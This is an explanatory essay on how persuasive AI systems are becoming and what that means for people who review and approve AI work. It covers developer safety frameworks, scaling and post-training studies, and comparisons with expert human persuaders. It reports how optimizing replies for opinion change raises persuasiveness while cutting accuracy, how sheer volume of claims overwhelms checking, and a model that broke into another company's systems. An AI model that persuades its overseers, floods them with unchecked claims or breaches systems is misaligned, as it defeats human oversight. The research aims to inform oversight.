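An argument cannot persuade an overseer who never reads it, whether or not the work can be tested. A reviewer can ignore the summary of a program and read the program instead, but a policy proposal is mostly argument, so a reviewer who ignores the argument has little left to judge. The overseer can still refuse the action. Refusing is safe when doing nothing is safe, as with an optional software update, but not in an emergency, and it is hard to keep refusing when competitors are approving such actions.

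Without tests, consultation and refusal are thus the most plausible advantages. Both depend heavily on how an organization arranges its reviews, not only on how hard its reviewers are to fool.

### How developers classify the risk

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they name the capabilities they consider most dangerous and commit to safeguards if a model reaches a set level. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

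OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. Its highest threshold described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The second version dropped the category on April 15, 2025. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also absent from its "research categories", the risks OpenAI considers worth studying but not ready to track.

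Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It may well have failed the last, since public opinion tends to change gradually and other people can argue back.

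OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for labeling the origin of AI content. When it announced the change, it said it would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A revised Model Spec, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, has honesty and human agency among its five central values. However, a rule about behavior describes what a model should do, while a capability threshold requires the developer to find out what the model could do if training had failed to instill the rule.

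Mowshowitz had objected to the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to provide part of the response but denied that this excuses the company, and he found its reasoning unconvincing. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics singled out the change.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and another had approached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. No replacement appears to have come out by the end of November 2026, so persuasion remains outside the framework.

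Google DeepMind (2025) added the risk five months after OpenAI removed it, announcing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes such a test. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to a comparison without AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. Afterward they measure both attitudes and behavior. The results cover how often a model manipulates people and how well it succeeds.

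Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, still includes the threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. Google labels the threshold exploratory and calls research on the subject nascent. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. Google used this reasoning to decide how much security the model needs, while OpenAI used similar reasoning to leave persuasion out.

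Neither decision is evidence of whether overseers can resist persuasion. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, the use of a model to harm others, and OpenAI's reasons also concern political influence and the abuse of its products. Both companies address the danger to oversight separately. OpenAI has a research category for models that undermine their own safeguards, including through deception, and Google has a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to get around basic oversight.

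Both frameworks also rely on people to judge the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to release it. At Google, a model that has reached a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released outside the company. If AI systems help write those documents, the people who apply the frameworks will be overseeing work that is hard to test.

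## How persuasiveness grows with model size and training

How much harder AI persuasiveness makes human oversight depends partly on how fast it grows and why. Developers can build larger models and train them on more text, or change the post-training. Larger models are more persuasive, but in the largest experiments so far, differences in post-training affected persuasiveness more than differences in size.

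In an early comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), Anthropic found that each generation of its Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before. Generations of a commercial model differ in size, training text and post-training, so the comparison could not show which of these caused the trend.

### Single messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of model size in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They took 22 openly available models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They gave all 22 the same brief post-training, on 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that differences in post-training could not explain the results. They then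 added GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best commercial models of early 2024. The developers keep the sizes of these two models secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, including abolishing the electoral college and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. About three quarters of them read one of the models' 720 messages and then rated their agreement with its position. A control group of about a fifth gave ratings without reading anything, and the rest read a message written by a person.

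A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.87. The peer-reviewed version, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, has the same figures. If a model grows from N₁ to N₂ parameters, the expected gain in points is

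1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

Doubling model size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 2.9. This is log-linear scaling, in which each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points. Adding another 2.9 points takes 90 billion more parameters, and the 2.9 after that take 900 billion more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the best models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their own slope suggests a larger gap than that, since 2.9 points is half the effect of an average message. They also note that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters. But each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for each commercial model, so a comparison of two models could easily miss a difference of two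 or three points. The overall slope is better evidence because it uses data from all the readers.

Model size also mattered more on some issues than on others. It made little difference on affirmative action and much more on the privatization of veterans' healthcare, where the messages were more persuasive in general. The researchers suggest that people are easier to persuade on issues that get less attention.

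Individual messages varied even more than the issues did. After accounting for differences between issues and models, the standard deviation between messages was 3.42 points, more than the gain from making a model ten times larger. Selection on approval can exploit this variation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, always choosing the best of 12 messages, with perfect predictions of their effects, would gain about 5.6 points. By the slope above, achieving the same gain through size alone would take a model more than 80 times larger. Nobody can predict persuasion perfectly, but selecting messages with even a mediocre predictor could add as much persuasiveness as a substantial increase in model size.

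### Whether size reaches a ceiling

The 2024 preprint forecast an "imminent ceiling" on how much model size could add to the persuasiveness of single messages. A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so the trend alone gives no reason to expect a ceiling. The forecast was based on an explanation of why larger models were more persuasive.

GPT-4 gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on the assigned topic and one for arguing the assigned side. In a sample of 200 messages, it had agreed with the researchers on 96% of judgments. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no persuasive effect on average. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the slope relating model size to persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. The best models already had perfect scores.

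A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a ceiling. Suppose every competent message moves readers by 8 points and every failed one by 0. A model that fails a quarter of the time averages 6 points, and one that never fails averages 8. The second model looks more persuasive only because it fails less often, and making it larger would not raise its average further.

The explanation is plausible for very small models, some of which wrote nonsense, but it is weaker as a forecast. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they warn that the score might be a proxy for some other quality they did not measure. Three yes-or-no questions also cannot distinguish an adequate argument from a brilliant one, so a model with a perfect score may still have a lot to learn about persuasion. The ceiling explanation does have some support, because none of the other features the researchers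 measured, such as length, readability and emotional language, reliably predicted which models were persuasive.

The published version adds a second reason to expect a ceiling. The researchers compared five curves, and a log-logistic curve, which levels off, fit best. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point at 3 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of the commercial models, and 1.25 points at 30 trillion. Under a power law, which keeps rising, the gain might be as much as 5 points.

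The data do not firmly establish which of these curves is right. The log-logistic curve was clearly better than the log-linear one on one standard measure of fit, but only slightly better on another that penalizes complexity more heavily. The curves also differ most at model sizes that nobody had tested. In the preprint's abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that greater size "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of such messages. In the published abstract, they changed "will not" to "may not".

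They put the ceiling at about 12 points and said it could be higher for models trained to persuade. They also limited the forecast to single messages from a model that knows nothing about the reader, so it does not cover an overseer who can question a system.

### Conversations with 19 models

Several of the same researchers then studied conversations, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a reported total of 76,977 participants. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns.

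This time the researchers measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model on text before post-training. They compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. Some were open models that the researchers had post-trained identically on 100,000 ordinary conversations, and the others had their developers' own post-training.

| Models | Gain in points per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
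|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

With post-training held constant, the open models clearly became more persuasive as compute increased. Among models post-trained by their developers, the researchers found no reliable slope. The interval for that slope includes both no gain and a gain about as large as the open models', though a direct test found that the two slopes probably differ. A more flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, so the researchers found no sign in conversations of the levelling off they had seen in single messages.

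Four commercial models from the third experiment show why the slope disappears. The compute figures are outside estimates, mostly by the research organization Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive impact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 beta | 12 | 9.05 |

The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models that probably used far more compute. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the older GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this gap to post-training because they assume the two versions are otherwise alike. Based on the slope they estimated, a model with 100 times the compute of the best models of the time would gain only 3.19 points.

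The slopes from the two studies are not directly comparable. The message study measured parameters, while the conversation study measured compute, which depends on both parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute also rises tenfold, and the message study's slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold and the same slope is 1.45 points per tenfold increase, close to the 1.59 found for conversations. The studies also used different countries, issues and formats. The researchers suggest that size may help more in conversation than in single messages, but comparing the two slopes can't show whether it does.

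### Diminishing returns and growth over time

Diminishing returns to compute can still mean steady growth from year to year, provided that compute itself keeps multiplying. If compute grows by a factor g each year and each tenfold increase adds b points, the annual gain is

b × log₁₀(g)

The compute estimates in the conversation study suggest a value for g. They are 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3 (released February 2025), a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. With b at 1.59, persuasive impact would then rise by about 1.1 points a year, or by 1.3 points with the slope for identical post-training. Each figure is calculated from only two models and one slope, and the study contains no forecast by year.

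If persuasiveness grew by 1.1 points a year from the study's figure of 10.6 points for a leading model, it would reach about 14 points after three years. Reaching 20 points would take eight and a half years and roughly 800,000 times as much compute. Developers may not be able to afford anything like that, and the researchers say it is unclear how long investment can sustain the growth. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would fall to about half a point a year.

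The extrapolation could also fail even if compute keeps growing. It uses a slope that does not reliably hold among developers' own models, and Grok-3, which supplies the endpoint for the growth rate, was less persuasive than a version of GPT-4o with about a twelfth of its compute. People may also have psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade them. But persuasiveness could instead grow much faster than the slope implies. The two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart, yet they differed in persuasiveness by about as much as three years of compute growth would add at the assumed rate. Developers' post-training plans would be more useful than model size for predicting how persuasive next year's models will be.

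### Training a model to be persuasive

Because outsiders cannot see how OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the researchers also ran their own post-training. In one method, they trained two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasiveness by 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

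A reward model worked much better. To build it, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, rather than which answer a rater would prefer. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one that the reward model predicted would change their opinion most.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points, from an average of 7.3 points without it. The July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much compute.

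The reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The selection model of approval predicts this. A developer's post-training might therefore make a model more persuasive on average while reducing the differences that further selection could exploit. That would do less harm when people compare two answers than when they decide whether to accept a single one.

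The experiment probably understates what a developer could achieve. The reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, although different instructions had quite different effects. The experiment also left the persuading model unchanged, whereas RLHF would have trained it on the reward model's scores.

These results show that a reward model can learn from past conversations which replies will persuade people, well enough to make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Ordinary RLHF does not reward changes of opinion, so the results are not evidence that it makes models persuasive.

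### What made the conversations persuasive

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to present a lot of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

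The effective instructions also produced more claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, accurate or not. Across the sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions in the study, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among developers' own models.

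However, the reward model led the Llama models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have picked replies for other qualities, perhaps better claims rather than more of them, but the study does not identify them.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the models each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and political party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

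*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, describes personalization as a decisive factor. It cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human who lacked it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information. The conversation study compared the same AI with and without the information, in a far larger sample, so its small estimate of personalization's effect is better evidence for short political conversations. Neither study tested an assistant that had worked with the same person for months.

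### The loss of accuracy

The researchers also checked whether the models' claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

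| Change | Persuasive impact (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to the Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training the Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to make up facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

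Instructions to use facts also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. A model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones (last row of the table). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried that lies are especially persuasive, but less so for an overseer, because listeners did not penalize the errors enough to give accurate models an advantage.

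Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold among models post-trained by their developers. In the second experiment, the checker rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims as inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The share for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older than GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points lower.

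In these experiments, the accuracy of models' political claims rose along with their persuasiveness when models became larger, but not when post-training or instructions made them more persuasive. Overseers should therefore worry more about persuasiveness that comes from optimizing for people's reactions than about persuasiveness that comes with general ability. However, the accuracy of political claims is only a rough proxy for the quality of code or research.

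To see how persuasive the methods could be when combined, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its instructions, its post-training and whether it had personal information. Opinions moved by 15.9 points in these conversations, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%, which works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of fewer than one. A listener who wanted to check every claim would have had four times as many to check.

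### Measurements of newer models

The conversation study covers no model released after March 2025. Later comparisons include newer models, but none separates the effects of size from those of post-training as cleanly.

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the main conclusions in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that persuasiveness increases with scale and that targeted post-training can increase it further. The institute's researchers helped lead the conversation study, so this is probably the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

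*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried, over several turns, to move people toward a set position on nine controversial topics. More capable models were more successful, especially advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some weaker models strengthened the opinion they were arguing against. Because general capability reflects both size and post-training, the correlation can't show which made the difference.

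In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models on both immigration and the minimum wage. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were about equal in second place, and Grok 4 was last. An earlier Grok had also been less persuasive than expected from its estimated compute. This again suggests that differences in how developers post-train their models affect persuasiveness.

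The researchers then tested a newer group of models, released in late 2025, and concluded that these were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Earlier research had found older models about as persuasive as the advertisements. This suggests that persuasiveness was still rising in late 2025, but two groups of commercial models are too few to estimate how fast, and they differ in too many ways to tell whether size or training caused the increase.

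## Whether AI persuasion stops near the human level

Organizations already use audits, cross-examination and second opinions to cope with persuasive people. If AI persuasiveness levels off near the human level, overseers can expect roughly the kind of pressure these arrangements handle now. But some people are much more persuasive than others. In one large 2026 experiment, the persuasive impact of human persuaders ranged from 4.7 points for randomly chosen members of the public to 9.7 points for champion debaters who had practiced against the AI. "Human level" therefore means little unless we specify which people, how they prepared, and whether they typed, talked or appeared in a video.

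### Why a plateau looked plausible

Language models learn to write from human text, so it was reasonable to guess that they would match human persuaders but not surpass them. The early results reviewed in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) fitted that guess. A debating system from 2021 fell short of human experts. By 2023, several teams had compared GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, with human writers. They found its messages about as persuasive as those of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and close to those of professional propagandists.

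Salvi and colleagues then tested GPT-4 in live debates and published the full results in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Each of 900 participants argued an assigned side of one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. The two sides exchanged an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

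This is the source of the 81.2% higher odds that *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites for GPT-4 with personal details against a human without them. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A second figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 64.4%, is easy to misread as the share of people whom GPT-4 persuaded. It is the same result in another form:

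1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons between a person who debated it and a person who debated a human, excluding ties. The figure would be 50% if GPT-4 and the human debaters were equally persuasive.

Without personal details, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which converts to a probability of 55%. The confidence interval runs from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, or from about 46% to 64%. These data are consistent with anything from a slight human advantage to a large AI one, so the experiment was too small to separate the two and does not prove a tie. It is also unclear whether the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article reported that they did, by a significant margin, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Correcting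 it raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07.

The rules also limited GPT-4 more than they limited people. Its instructions allowed only one or two sentences per stage, while the human opponents wrote longer texts.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI and human persuaders were about equal on average. The results differed widely between studies, mostly because of the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average over such different conditions is weak evidence that AI persuasion stops near the human level.

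### The comparison with expert persuaders

Most of the human persuaders in the early studies were not especially skilled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for better ones in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the three experiments on opinion, all of them were instructed to lead with facts and evidence.

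| Human persuaders | Their persuasive impact | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The researchers found the tournament winners by having 1,154 people compete over three weeks and inviting roughly the top tenth. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues themselves, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

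An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. In the first two experiments, the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9. Most people held only 8 to 25 conversations, which makes raw scores noisy, so the researchers adjusted each score toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's. If everyone were as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16.

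The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). An overseer's expertise might reduce the AI's advantage in a similar way, but the difference in this study was small, and an organization's experts usually know far more about their subject than a well-informed survey participant knows about an issue such as pensions.

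Coaching did little for the debaters. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made about half again as many factual claims. Their persuasive impact rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. (The comparable lead before coaching is 6.0 points, because here the researchers compared each group with the AI's results in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table comes from a pooled estimate.)

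In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus, talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective is based on these estimates, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is estimated more precisely, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

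Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in a questionnaire, although its instructions covered only one of them. People who liked a conversation may simply have given it high marks on every technique.

These experiments rule out a plateau at the level of the best available human persuaders, at least in typed conversations between strangers.

### How much of the lead is speed and volume

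The AI had far higher throughput than the debaters, meaning it produced more text in a given time. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether reply speed and length mattered by randomly assigning some participants to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the same models were 4.2 points more persuasive. Because participants were assigned at random, the limits must have caused the drop.

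When the AI was limited to the same throughput as people, it was about as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study. Without that limit, it was clearly more persuasive. Message for message, its arguments were not noticeably better than a coached champion's. This partly supports the idea of a plateau. The guess that imitating human text would produce human-level arguments looks roughly right for these models, but it did not account for how much more a machine can say in a quarter of an hour.

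A model trained to persuade in 50 words might beat the debaters instead of tying with them. The models in the study had no such training. The researchers imposed the word limit through instructions, which the models followed loosely.

The researchers think this is because more text lets the AI make more factual claims. Under the limit, claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact.

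That correlation is limited evidence because it compares the averages of a small number of groups, only four of them human, and a world champion differs from a random survey participant in many ways besides the number of claims they make. The experiment with the slower AI does establish cause and effect, but only for shorter messages and longer waits combined. People who wait a minute and a half for two sentences may lose interest whatever the sentences contain.

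The tie between the coached debaters and the limited AI also fits poorly with claims as the main cause. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 54%, from about 3 to about 4.6. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, going from 4.6 claims to 12 should add about 3.6 points, well outside the interval for the tie. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive individually, or something else in the AI's longer messages contributed to their effect.

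*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* gives another reason for doubt, because it found no overall gain from the same instruction to rely on information. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The best predictor of persuasion was how much the chatbot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a representative, though a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people it has already persuaded.

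An experiment that varied the number of claims while holding length and delay fixed would settle whether the claims themselves persuade people. If they do, overseers could sensibly respond to a long report by checking a few of its claims at random. If volume persuades in some other way, perhaps by making the report seem thorough, spot checks would leave that impression intact.

### The study credited to the University of Cambridge

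In July 2026, a month after the expert comparison appeared, Metro's Dutch article *Onderzoek* reported a seemingly contrary result. It credited the University of Cambridge with finding that chatbots and people were equally persuasive about immigration. The article described four groups of participants. Two groups talked to an AI, one watched a video of a person, and one watched a neutral video.

That design matches the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who worked at Yale. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reported on July 20 that their paper had appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Cambridge University Press publishes that journal, which is probably the source of the mistake.

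The experiment had 5,198 participants. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the three-minute video, a teacher made the same case by describing students he had known. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no difference to its immediate effect.

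This result does not conflict with the expert comparison. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was nearly two years old when the result was reported in July 2026. The researchers had also picked the video because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote only 258 words over five turns, or about 52 words per message, almost exactly the length that Hackenburg and colleagues later imposed on their slower AI. Its instructions also stressed listening and building rapport, while the later models were told to present facts. Based on the throughput experiment, one would expect such a chatbot to roughly tie with a strong human persuader.

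In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Again the chatbot was not more persuasive, and on the full scale the advertisements were slightly more persuasive.

In August 2025, three of the same researchers tested newer models on the immigration question again for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. But the chatbots wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as before, so it is hard to tell whether their arguments were better or just more numerous.

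A few months later the researchers tested more models. The two rounds are not directly comparable, because the chatbots argued only against raising the minimum wage in the first and against whatever each participant believed in the second. But Grok 4 was tested in both, so its results can be used as a reference point for comparing them. The figures are percentage points of support on the minimum wage.

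| Developer | August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 | November 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | −1.0 | GPT-5: 14.5 | 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | 1.4 | Gemini 3: 13.6 | 2.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | – | Grok 4: 10.7 | – |

Each newer model led Grok 4 by more than its predecessor had. This is weak evidence that persuasiveness is still growing, because the standard errors are all above one point and chance could explain the pattern. In the expert comparison, too, one of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive.

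### How long the effects last, and whether that helps an overseer

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to answer the questions again. About ten months had passed since the conversations with laypeople and debaters, and about five since those with canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had planned the experiments in advance, but not this survey.

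Much of the loss in persuasive effect comes early, as it did for the GPT-4o conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month in a similar experiment before the 2024 US election.

This is reassuring for elections, since few voters talk to a chatbot on the way to the polling station, but much less so for an overseer who decides on the spot. Someone who approves a model's release has to stay persuaded only until the approval takes effect, and regret ten months later changes nothing if the decision cannot be undone. Most changes to code can be undone, so a later review by the same person would help there. Waiting before deciding would help less than it might seem, because Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five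 weeks, and most organizations would not delay a decision that long.

The experiments differ from oversight in other ways, some of which matter little. Participants communicated only by text and were paid for their attention, but the same is true of most people who review AI work.

A bigger difference is that participants had little at stake. Even the money they donated was a bonus they had received minutes earlier, and none of them had a reputation or safety record to protect.

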